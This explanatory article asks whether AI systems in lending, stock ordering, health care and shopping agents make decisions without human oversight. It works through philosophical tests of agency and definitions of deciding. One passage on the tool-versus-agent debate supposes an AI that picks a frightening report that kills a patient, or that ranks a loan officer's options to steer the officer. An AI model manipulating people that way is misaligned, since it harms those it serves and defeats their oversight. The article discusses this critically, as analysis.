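# Whether AI systems make decisions without human oversight

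## The claim that AI decides without people

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide cases, with or without human involvement. Lenders use software to approve or refuse loans, retailers use it to order stock, and health insurers use it to check whether a treatment qualifies for payment. Much of this software now relies on artificial intelligence (AI), and people often say that AI systems in finance, logistics and health care already make decisions without human oversight.

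The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a strong form of the claim at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he called AI an agent and not just another tool, because it can "make decisions by itself". He compared AI to a knife that decides for itself, instead of leaving its owner to decide, whether to cut salad or murder someone.

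Other versions of the claim are more modest. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) write that AI systems already pilot vehicles, make financial trades and regulate dangerous industrial processes. They add that a driverless car must sometimes act too quickly to consult a human controller. In a reversed version of the claim, a person is present but has little influence on the decision. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader, the chief operating officer of a technology company, describes a credit officer who studies a risk score and approves a loan after software has already settled what deserves the officer's attention and which option comes first.

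### Three questions in one claim

Claims that AI decides without people combine three questions: whether the system makes the decision or only supplies information to someone who does, whether a human oversees it, and how often AI decides without oversight.

Whether an AI system decides, whether a human oversees it, and how often AI decides without oversight are three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. Software may settle a case while a person watches and can stop it, and a device may run unwatched for years although few people would say it decides anything. The questions also need different kinds of evidence. The first depends largely on what "decide" means, and the second on what particular people in an organisation can do and actually do. The third is a matter of counting, but two researchers who disagree about deciding or oversight could study the same bank and reach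 different totals.

A dispute in American health care shows how easily people can confuse the questions. In January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a trial called WISeR in six states. For certain treatments, doctors there can request approval in advance or face a review before Medicare pays. Private technology companies use AI to help handle the requests. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes the case of Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with severe back pain, whom Medicare refused a steroid injection three times. At the third refusal, Magnuson learned that AI had made the decision.

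Yet Knowles also reports that whenever the AI denies a treatment, a clinician at the company must review the denial by hand. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, goes further, stating in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that a licensed clinician, "not a machine", makes any recommendation to refuse. CMS says it aims to automate approvals wherever possible, but the headline and the patient's anger concern refusals, where the rules require a person. Neither the rules nor the headline can settle the second and third questions, which are whether the clinicians exercise real judgement and how many requests pass through without a clinician looking at them.

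### Learned systems, scores and policies

In older decision software, programmers wrote rules such as "if the applicant is under 18, refuse." In a learned system, engineers instead fit the software's behaviour to data or rewards. The system starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To fit it to data, engineers repeatedly run it on past examples, measure how far its outputs are from the right answers, and use a training procedure to adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. To fit it to rewards, they let the system try actions and use the procedure to strengthen those that lead to a higher reward. For example, the program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Chai and Railton report that, according to its developers, it played better as they removed human input. In both methods, people choose the data or the reward, but nobody writes the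 rule that the finished system follows.

Many machine-learning systems give each case a number, called a score. A credit score may estimate the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. A score doesn't determine an outcome until someone sets a cut-off, the value at which the outcome switches, for example from approval to refusal.

Suppose a lender earns £100 on each loan that is repaid and loses £900 on each default. If *p* is the probability of default, the expected gain from lending is 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p*, or 100 − 1,000*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.1. A lender who cares only about expected profit will set the cut-off at 10%, approving an applicant with a score of 9% and refusing one with a score of 11%. If the lender becomes more cautious and lowers the cut-off to 8%, it will also refuse the applicant at 9%, although neither the applicant nor the learned system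 has changed.

The score and the cut-off together make up what computer scientists call a policy, which is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. Here the system observes an application and outputs an approval or a refusal. A policy can be a single line of code, or it can be encoded in billions of parameters that no one can read as a rule.

### The agent loop

A language model is a system trained to produce text. Developers build a language-model agent by connecting the model to software that lets it act and running it in a loop until a task is done.

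At the start of each turn of the loop, the surrounding software gives the model the user's request, a description of the available tools, such as a web browser or a mailbox, and a record of what has happened so far. The model then chooses an action by producing text, which can include a command to use one of the tools. The software carries out the command and adds the result, such as the contents of a web page, to the record. Then the model runs again on the longer record. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer, when it reaches a limit on steps, or when a person halts it. Developers can also make the software wait for a person's approval before it carries out a command.

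OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched agents of this kind in September 2026 under the name "dots". A dot can read a user's connected apps in the background without being asked. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. The tester's dot detected the omission, prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved. This is a company's anecdote about its own product, but it shows that a person can be involved only at the last step, approving an action that the software chose and prepared unprompted.

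### Five examples

Five machines, from the very simple to the very new, will serve as test cases throughout.

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is colder than a set temperature. Someone in the house chooses that temperature and can change it at any time, but the heating comes on without anyone approving it each time.

An **automated external defibrillator** is a portable device for treating a person whose heart has stopped pumping. A bystander attaches its pads to the patient's chest, and the device analyses the heart rhythm to check whether an electric shock could help. On semi-automatic models the bystander must press a button to give the shock, while fully automatic models give it after a warning, without a button press.

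A credit-scoring model uses facts from a loan application and the applicant's borrowing record to calculate a score. The lender's software compares the score with a cut-off and approves or refuses the loan. People at the lender choose the cut-off, and a loan officer may look at borderline applications.

A retailer's **stock-ordering system** is a learned system that forecasts each product's sales in each shop and sends orders to suppliers. Planners set its targets and limits and typically look only at unusual orders.

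A **purchasing agent** is a language-model agent that can search for goods, fill a basket and pay. OpenAI added this ability to its dots on 13 November 2026. The agent pays without access to the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a fingerprint or face scan.

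### Case decisions and rule-setting decisions

Much of the disagreement about whether machines decide comes from using "decision" for two things. A case decision settles a single case, such as one loan, one order or one dose. A rule-setting decision sets the objective, cut-off or limits for many cases. If a critic says that a bank's software decides who gets a loan, and the bank replies that its managers decide, both can be right, because the critic means the decisions on individual applications and the bank means the choice of cut-off.

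| Example | Case decision | Who or what settles the case | Rule-setting decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Whether to heat the room now | The device | The occupant picks the temperature |
| Defibrillator | Whether to shock this patient | The device, together with the bystander on semi-automatic models | The makers choose which heart rhythms call for a shock |
| Credit-scoring model | Whether to grant this loan | The lender's software, or a loan officer in borderline cases | Managers choose the cut-off |
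| Stock-ordering system | How much of this product to order today | The learned system, or a planner for unusual orders | Managers choose targets and order limits |
| Purchasing agent | Whether to buy this item | The user, who approves each purchase | The user or the provider sets limits on what the agent may buy |

Confusing the two kinds of decision leads to mistakes about who decided what. Even if nobody looked at an application, people chose the cut-off and chose to let the software apply it. But the managers who chose the cut-off had never heard of the applicant, so their choice does not mean that a person decided this application.

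People set many of the Medicare trial's rules before the first request arrived. Medicare's coverage criteria already existed. CMS chose the treatments and the states, and decided to pay the companies a percentage of the savings from their reviews and to penalise them for inappropriate denials. None of these choices concerns Magnuson or any other single patient, but all of them can affect how cases are decided, and a clinician who reviews one refusal does not reopen them.

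Purchasing agents show how a user's role can shift from deciding individual cases to setting rules. At present the user decides on each purchase. Steele quotes OpenAI's expectation that users will in time "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within spending limits, purchase categories or time periods that they set beforehand. The user would then set the rules once, and the agent would decide on perhaps dozens of purchases under them. The model inside the agent could stay the same. Sellers also set rules. Amazon moved to block a rival agent, Meta's Muse, from shopping on its site, and United Airlines announced restrictions on agents' access to its digital platforms.

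Harari's image of a knife that chooses between salad and murder describes a choice of ends, which resembles a rule-setting decision more than a case decision. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, people mostly supply the goals of AI agents, as a passenger gives a driverless car its destination, and the systems are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. The knife image therefore overstates what these systems decide. They do still choose means, and that choice can matter a great deal to other people, such as a pedestrian in the car's path.

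The boundary between deciding one case and setting the rule for all cases is not perfectly sharp. If a lender lets software search for the most profitable cut-off, its managers have chosen only the objective. In a machine-learning system, the training procedure also sets how much each fact about an applicant counts, which is neither a decision about one case nor a rule that a manager picked.

### Why the wording matters

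The choice of words affects who gets the blame. A 1979 IBM training manual, quoted in *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), argued that nobody can hold a computer accountable and that it therefore "must never make a management decision". Companies have since handed many such decisions to software, and the phrase "the AI decided" can suggest that no one at the company did. The compliance specialist L. Stephan Vincze calls replacing accountable human judgement with AI "moral outsourcing", and argues in *Who's in control of your business?* (2026) that neither "system said so" nor blaming the vendor is a defence. This is an opinion about where responsibility ought to lie, and courts may see particular cases differently. The distinction between cases and rules supports it, though, because even where software settled the case, some person chose the cut-off or removed the reviewer and can be asked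 to justify that choice.

Legal duties can also depend on whether a person took part in a decision. CMS requires a clinician to review refusals but not approvals, so whether a clinician took part matters a good deal in a dispute over a refusal. Some data-protection laws give people special rights when software makes a decision alone.

Political statements about "control" add a further ambiguity to public beliefs about AI. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is about AI that builds better AI with little or no human involvement, but a reader could take the principle as a demand that a person approve every loan and every order. Burnham wants human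 control "at every level" of AI development, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The first of Burnham's four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. A stock-ordering system could meet that standard without anyone approving any orders, as long as the planners would notice a run of bad orders and could stop it. Burnham did not call for the much stricter standard of case-by-case review, in which a person looks at each case before its outcome takes effect.

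Everyday automation could still lead to what a House of Lords Library briefing calls a "passive" loss of control, which could come about if people stopped exercising appropriate oversight over AI systems. Even if no machine improved itself, it would be enough for planners to stop checking the orders, or for loan officers to approve every application with a favourable score.

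## What separates an agent from a tool

Engineers would usually call a route planner a tool, meaning a system that produces an output, such as the quickest way home, for a person who then acts on it. They would call a driverless car, which works out a route and follows it, an agent, meaning a system that selects and carries out actions towards a goal. Harari relied on the same contrast in Davos.

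Agents are hard to distinguish from tools by their goals, because nobody can find a goal by opening up a machine. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore looked for indirect tests of whether a machine has one. These tests give conflicting results, sometimes for machines as simple as a thermostat.

### Predicting a system from its goals

The best-known test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it works as its makers intended, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose,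 and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People play against chess computers this way when they expect the program to leave a knight alone because taking it would mean losing a rook.

Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. He excluded objects such as the lectern in a lecture hall. One could predict that the lectern will stay where it is by ascribing to it a desire to be at the centre of the civilised world, but the ascription adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew that the lectern would do nothing. Dennett argued that an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it works is an objective fact.

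A planner who cannot read a stock-ordering system's parameters can still use the intentional stance to predict what it will do. If the planner treats the system as aiming to avoid empty shelves and having the information that a hot weekend is coming, they can predict a larger order of ice cream. An observer can predict a defibrillator's behavior very well from the list of heart rhythms that trigger a shock. Ascribing to it the aim of saving the patient adds nothing and would wrongly suggest that it might do something about a bleeding wound. Dennett counted the thermostat among intentional systems, but only as a degenerate case. Its few "beliefs" are barely about heat, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

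One weakness of the test is that people ascribe goals too readily. Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* cites a 1944 demonstration by Heider and Simmel in which viewers saw agency in moving geometric shapes. Wong also doubts that behaviour alone can establish agency. If researchers found nothing inside a system that could plausibly support it, they would surely withdraw the label, however convincing the system's behaviour. Dennett has an answer to the first worry, because the test is predictive success, not a viewer's impression. But that answer requires a way to measure how much better we can predict behaviour from a goal than from a rule.

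### Weighing a goal against a rule

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation that compares two kinds of explanation for a series of actions. A device explanation is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent explanation is a goal and the assumption that the system mostly picks the actions that best serve it.

Let *D* be the probability of the observed actions averaged over many possible rules, and let *A* be their probability averaged over the possible goals. An observer who begins with no preference gives each kind of explanation a prior probability of ½. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability, which is the probability once the observer has seen the evidence:

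P(agent | behaviour) = ½*A* / (½*A* + ½*D*) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

The averaging matters because some rule will fit almost any behaviour. A very large family of rules spreads its probability thinly across them, so it gains little from containing one that happens to fit.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A rule could use only the square in front of the triangle and its last move, which still allows more than 100 trillion rules. The possible goals were the four balloons. In one run, the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps. The negative natural logarithm of the probability, where a lower number means a better explanation, was 18.01 for devices and 37.48 for agents, so the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. In another run, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The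 figures were 18.16 for devices and 11.31 for agents, so the odds were about 940 to one in favour of an agent, a posterior probability of roughly 99.9%.

The method can classify a system as an agent even when it acts inefficiently. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent. The result depends more on which explanations the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the agent explanations included agents that change their minds, the agent score was 30.30, against 64.49 for devices (lower is better). Without them, the agent score rose to 92.14, and the method classified the triangle as a device.

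For a thermostat, the rule "heat when the room is cold" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple, so it could be classed as either an agent or a tool. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe by its goal, which takes only a few words to state, than by its rule, which is an enormous list of seemingly arbitrary numbers. A stock-ordering system is similar, since a few targets for waste and empty shelves can summarise thousands of daily orders.

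### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper points out that a method which looks only at actual behaviour could mistake a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe for an agent with the goal of stopping the water. It adds that the method of Orseau and colleagues has little information to use when a system makes a single two-way choice, such as whether to give a shock.

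Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (*D*), which affects where it ends up (*X*), which affects whether it gets some cheese (*U*). A causal graph, in which arrows stand for direct influence, shows this as *D* → *X* → *U*. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30.

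The graph has a second layer, with one node for what governs each of the three variables: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese. An experimenter changes the last two separately and gives the mouse repeated trials to learn about each change.

1. The experimenter puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten. Going left now wins with probability 0.70, and the mouse switches to the left. This earns an arrow from the placing of the cheese to the decision rule.
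2. With the cheese back where it was, the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. Left is again the better choice, the mouse switches, and the graph gains an arrow from the ice to the decision rule.
3. The experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

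In this graph, the cheese is not a means to anything else, so the procedure identifies it as the mouse's objective and the choice of left or right as a decision. The procedure rules out the rock at the first step because the rock would not behave differently if the pipe were wider.

If someone swapped a thermostat's heater for a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained with rewards, which would change their policy only if engineers retrained them.

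A credit-scoring model is in the same position. If a government began insuring lenders against defaults, turning away risky applicants would no longer save the lender money, but the model would keep turning them away until staff retrained it or moved the cut-off. On this definition, the agent is the lender together with its model. The purchasing agent is harder to classify. Its parameters are also fixed, but a user can tell it that a shop now charges for returns, and it can pick another shop during the same task. Kenton and colleagues similarly remark that people are easy to classify as agents partly because one can tell them in words that their actions will have different consequences.

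The table applies the three tests to all five examples. The works themselves discuss only the thermostat.

| Example | Does ascribing a goal help to predict it? (Dennett) | Does a goal or a rule explain it better? (Orseau and colleagues) | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? (Kenton and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Slightly | About equal | No, but its designers would |
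| Defibrillator | Hardly | A rule | No, but its makers would |
| Credit-scoring model | Somewhat, for an outsider who cannot see the score | A rule if the model is simple; unclear if it is large | Not until staff retrain it or move the cut-off |
| Stock-ordering system | Yes | A goal | Only if it keeps learning from new data |
| Purchasing agent | Yes | A goal | Often, if it can detect the change or someone describes it |

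### Whether the answer depends on the frame

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we choose to include its designers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency in general depends on such choices. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a commitment before looking for each of these properties, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

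An observer can draw the boundary between an agent and the world in different places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which an observer may treat as part of the person or as part of the world. Similarly, the boundary of an AI purchasing agent might contain only the language model, or it might include the software that carries out the model's commands or the user who approves the payment.

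Abel and colleagues identify the source of action with a test from Kenton and colleagues, who concede that its result depends on which variables the graph includes. For instance, many learning programs have one part that picks actions and another that predicts the reward to guide those choices. Such a program counts as two agents in a detailed graph but as one in a coarser graph.

Observers can too easily attribute goals to a system. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal. Mathematically, an objective that gives every outcome zero reward is consistent with any behaviour. To rule out such empty goals, an observer needs an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's criterion of usefulness.

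Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. The stock-ordering system seems to adapt, because it orders more when the forecast is hot. But if its policy always gives the same order for the same forecast and stock level, one can equally call it a fixed function that never adapts.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency, which requires all four properties, is relative to a frame. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument shows only that at least two plausible frames can lead to different conclusions about whether the same system is an agent, not that both frames are equally good for every purpose. For example, someone walking along a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 205 km/h relative to the track. Both speeds are correct, but only the second matters when deciding whether it is safe to step off.

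The purpose of a question often determines much of how to examine a system. Someone who wants to know whether a bad order will be caught should treat everything that runs between one human check and the next as part of the system. Someone who wants to know whether a thermostat regulates a room should open a window, because a broken thermostat won't respond.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a settled principle for choosing frames, and each side in a dispute may pick the one that suits it. A lender can draw the boundary around the whole company and say the company refused the loan, while the applicant can draw it around the software and say the software did. Neither statement is false, but neither is much use until the speaker says where the boundary lies.

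### Five scores in place of a verdict

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung scores systems on five dimensions instead of giving a single yes or no. Dung calls direct impact "efficacy" and acting for reasons "intentionality". A system with no goal-directedness is not an agent, whatever else it can do. The scores below apply Dung's criteria to a credit-scoring model and to a purchasing agent, as an example of a language-model agent.

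| Dimension | What it measures | Credit-scoring model | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking or maintaining some state in many different situations | Little or none; it calculates a number, like a pocket calculator | Clear; if one shop has sold out, it can try another |
| Autonomy | Starting without a prompt and, at a higher level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Low; it learned from data but does nothing until an application arrives | Medium; it usually starts on request, though some agents also act unprompted |
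| Direct impact | Affecting the world without someone else's help | None if a loan officer acts on the score; some if software does | Some; it fills the basket but needs approval to pay |
| Long-term planning | Making choices that depend on one another over a long period | None; it scores each application separately | Some; it searches, compares and then buys |
| Acting for reasons | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them | None | Disputed; it can state reasons, but they may not be what produced the action |

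Dung says that one system is more of an agent than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By that rule, a thermostat is more of an agent than a credit-scoring model that only informs a loan officer. The thermostat holds a temperature steady against disturbances, starts by itself and switches the heating on without help. Neither system plans or acts for reasons, so they tie on those dimensions. The comparison is useful, though it may sound absurd, because it shows that learning from data makes a system more capable and harder to understand without making it an agent.

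A fully automatic defibrillator scores higher than a semi-automatic one only on direct impact, because it needs no button press. The stock-ordering system scores on planning if it factors the shop's needs for next week into today's order.

Dung's measure of direct impact also depends on the people around the machine. The score is nil if a person must take every action, low if a person supervises and corrects the system, and high if it acts without help or monitoring. Other researchers similarly grade autonomy by the role left to the user. Under Dung's measure, adding a supervisor makes the machine less of an agent, even though the machine itself hasn't changed. Studies of oversight that use the profile should therefore record what the software can do separately from who is watching it.

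### A looser word in computer science

Some philosophers think that computer scientists apply the word "agent" too broadly. Wong notes that the standard textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from their environment and perform actions, without defending the premise that AI systems can act. The philosophers Floridi and Sanders use an even broader definition, on which anything that initiates a change in its environment is an agent. They accept that this definition does not distinguish a human being from an earthquake.

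Van Lier objects in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* that "agent" then means little more than "cause". Van Lier would reserve the word for things that events can be "up to". Such an agent behaves in fairly stable patterns but can depart from them, so the agent itself finally settles what happens. Van Lier leaves open whether this covers a self-driving laboratory, where an AI system designs experiments and a robot carries them out. The laboratory takes over work that only researchers used to do, but one could also describe it as higher-level automation.

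The disagreement continued at a May 2026 symposium of philosophers and computer scientists, which Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that philosophers use "agent" for something that pursues its own ends, while computer scientists use it for systems that pursue goals someone else has assigned. Anandi Hattiangadi denied that language models are agents in any meaningful sense, arguing that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Xabier Barandiaran denied it too, because language models do not maintain themselves as living things do.

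At the symposium, Jeff Sebo replied by distinguishing levels of agency. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on these and revise them for reasons. Sebo thought people should ask which capacities matter for the question at hand, and should not hold AI to a stricter standard than humans, whose own goals depend a good deal on biology and upbringing.

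This reply works well for questions about oversight. If software selects an order and sends it to a supplier, the order can go out unchecked, and the software needs only minimal agency to do this. But the reply doesn't justify treating an agent at one level as an agent at another. A company that calls its software an agent in the minimal sense has not shown that the software, rather than the company, should answer for a mistake. People also disagree about whether deciding requires consciousness or goals of one's own.

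### One model in two products

A user of a chat program asks for a letter demanding a refund, reads the draft, and decides whether to send it. If a developer connects the same language model, with the same parameters, to a mailbox and runs it in a loop, the resulting system can write and send the letter. The model is a tool in the chat program but part of an agent in the second system. Dung therefore denies that language models directly affect the world unless developers augment them.

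The labels "agent" and "tool" apply to the whole deployed system, which includes the model, the software around it, its permissions and any approval it must wait for. A credit score, for example, may be shown to a loan officer at one bank and trigger automatic refusals at another. A vendor's claim that "our model is only a tool" may be true of the model even if the product built on it is an agent. A single setting, such as whether the user must approve each purchase, can determine which label fits the product.

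The question of what separates an agent from a tool predates AI agent products. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers might avoid much of the danger of very powerful AI by building tools rather than agents. His example was a mapping program, which plans and displays a route but leaves the driving to a person.

Critics doubted that displaying an answer was always harmless. Participants in the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* considered a medical system that searches for whatever report would make a disease disappear, and chooses one so frightening that it kills the patient. One participant replied that this system is designed as an agent, and that a tool would keep the search for an answer separate from the choice of how to present it. This distinction applies even when a person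 takes the final action. If a system ranks a loan officer's options to get a particular response from the officer, rather than by accuracy as a tool would, it is pursuing a goal through the officer.

The essayist Gwern raised a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He defined tool AIs as systems confined to tasks such as classification and prediction, with humans approving and carrying out every action. He argued that they would lose out to agents that act on their own and learn from the results, because tools would be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable. *Tools want to become agents* makes the related argument that a tool asked for the best plan to achieve something may well recommend using itself, since it is one of its owner's most effective resources.

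The commercial part of Gwern's prediction has held up well. Companies now sell agents to the public, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, says they build agents because users want them. The claim about intelligence is harder to assess now that the same model can be used in both tools and agents. Gwern's division also doesn't fit every current system. When someone shops with one of OpenAI's dots, a human approves the purchase, as with a tool, but the software carries it out.

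## What counts as a decision in a learned system

*Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), by the philosopher James Moor, distinguishes two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, deciding is only selecting a course of action, however the selection came about, so someone who picks a card for a conjuror has decided. In the broad sense, deciding also includes what leads up to the selection, such as investigating and evaluating the options. When a user approves a purchase that an agent has found, compared and put in a basket, it isn't obvious how much of the decision the user has made. The user decides in the narrow sense, but the agent has done much of the investigating and evaluating that the broad sense includes.

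Moor's example of a computer deciding in the broad sense was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, far too many for any machine, so the program looked only a few moves ahead. It scored each position it could reach using a weighted sum of board features, and used those scores to pick a move. It learned the weights by playing many games, some against itself, and eventually beat a champion. Moor called this a paradigm of decision making, and rejected the objections that deciding requires consciousness and that only a computer's users decide.

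The simplest credit-scoring models also add up weighted features, but they always have the same two options, approving or declining an application, and someone has already set which scores lead to each. Samuel's program, by contrast, worked out which moves were available and where each might lead.

### Settling what to do

Many philosophers don't count weighing the options as part of a decision. In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, Mele (2018) describes deciding to do something as a momentary act of forming an intention to do it, with any reasoning coming beforehand. In his view, people decide only when they are uncertain about what to do. He gives the example of unlocking his office door one morning, which he did without deciding to because he had no doubt about what to do. He is willing to count pressing one of two equally good buttons as deciding, so the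 options need not differ in any way that matters.

*Free Will Lexicon*, by Haggard, Mele and colleagues, is less strict about uncertainty. It allows that a hungry person who can have either a favourite meal or a banana chooses the meal, even if the person never hesitated. It also distinguishes deciding what to do from deciding that something is true. Many learned systems do only something like the second. A credit score estimates whether a borrower will default, and refusing the loan is a further step. A defibrillator classifies a heart rhythm before the device or its user delivers a shock.

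If deciding means forming an intention, a machine without intentions never decides, and philosophers disagree about whether any machine has them. A weaker version of Mele's account requires only that a system settle a matter that was open until then. Software with a fixed policy may still leave a matter open until it runs, even though it always gives the same application the same answer. Samuel's program, with its weights fixed, would play the same move every time in the same position, but nobody could know the move without running the search. People usually have to run a large learned system to find out what it will do, whereas anyone can tell from a thermostat's dial what it will do at 17 degrees.

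*Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd, 2014) defends the common view that deciding is something people actively do, but it also describes philosophers who think human decisions are passive. Galen Strawson, for instance, compares the step from reasons to a choice to a rational reflex. If Strawson is right, being automatic does not distinguish a machine's selections from a person's. This would answer people who object that software cannot decide because its output follows automatically from its input.

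### Evidence and commitment

A definition from neuroscience is easier to apply to software, because each of its parts is a calculation. *The Neural Basis of Decision Making* (Gold and Shadlen, 2007) defines a decision as deliberation that results in commitment, as when a jury weighs the evidence and gives a verdict. In this account, the brain combines evidence, prior expectations and the value of the possible outcomes into a single quantity, the decision variable. A decision rule then turns this quantity into a choice. The simplest rule sets a criterion, a value that the decision variable must reach.

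Their toy example has a bag with two coins, a fair one and a trick coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone draws a coin and must work out which it is by tossing it. Each toss adds to a running total the logarithm of how much likelier the result is with the trick coin:

- heads adds ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.182
- tails adds ln(0.4/0.5), or about −0.223

For an error rate of 5%, the person stops and answers "trick" when the total reaches ln 19, about 2.94, and "fair" when it falls to −2.94. A run of 17 heads or 14 tails is enough to reach a limit, but it usually takes a longer mixture of both. To make fewer errors, the person must set the limits further from zero and toss for longer.

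A credit score resembles the decision variable, and the lender's cut-off resembles the criterion. But the scoring system has no rule for when to stop gathering evidence. It produces a number from a fixed set of facts, whereas the person with the coin continues until the evidence is strong enough. A purchasing agent that can check a sixth shop before it buys is more like the person with the coin.

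There is good evidence that brains do something like this. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 neurons at once in an area of the parietal cortex while two monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Earlier researchers had averaged over many trials and seen a smooth rise in activity. On individual trials, Steinemann and colleagues found a signal that fluctuated as noisy evidence came in and helped predict what the monkey would choose and how long it would take. However, *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* notes that it is still unclear whether that area, or any other single area, is essential to the process. Researchers can read a choice from activity in one part of the brain without showing that the choice depends on that part,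 and studies of language models face the same difficulty.

### Who decides in a scoring system

The earlier calculation of a lender's cut-off works for any profit and loss. A lender that makes *g* on each repaid loan and loses *L* on each default can expect to gain when the estimated probability of default, *p*, satisfies

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*)

With *g* = £200 and *L* = £1,800, the cut-off is 200/2,000, or 10%. An applicant with an estimated probability of 12% would bring an expected loss of £40 (0.88 × 200 − 0.12 × 1,800), so the software refuses the loan. Then the lender raises its interest rate and *g* goes up to £300. The cut-off moves to 300/2,100, about 14.3%. The same applicant now brings an expected gain of £48, and the software approves. The model has not changed, and neither has the applicant's score. (A higher rate might in practice make default more likely, which the example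 ignores.)

It is hard to name one person or thing that decided to approve this loan. The training procedure set how much each fact about the applicant counts towards the 12%. Whoever raised the interest rate moved the cut-off, perhaps without thinking about applicants near it. The software compared two numbers, which is a decision in Moor's narrow sense but hardly in the broad one. A good deal of weighing took place over months and across several departments, but nobody weighed anything about this applicant in particular.

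Moor gave an example of how a company can overstate a computer's role. A spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, but people chose the size of the layoff and the criterion, and the computer only listed the 20% of employees with the least seniority. A bank can also understate what its software does, by saying a score is only advice when loan officers nearly always follow it. The European Union's highest court has ruled that a score can itself be a decision.

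*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) quotes an earlier study of bail that criticised machine learning for typically concentrating on the link from data to prediction rather than the link from prediction to decision. An organisation that uses a score may also apply a cut-off that an outside committee chose. For example, the same paper cites the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which recommends yearly surveillance for patients whose predicted risk is below 1.7% and some form of preventive treatment for those above it.

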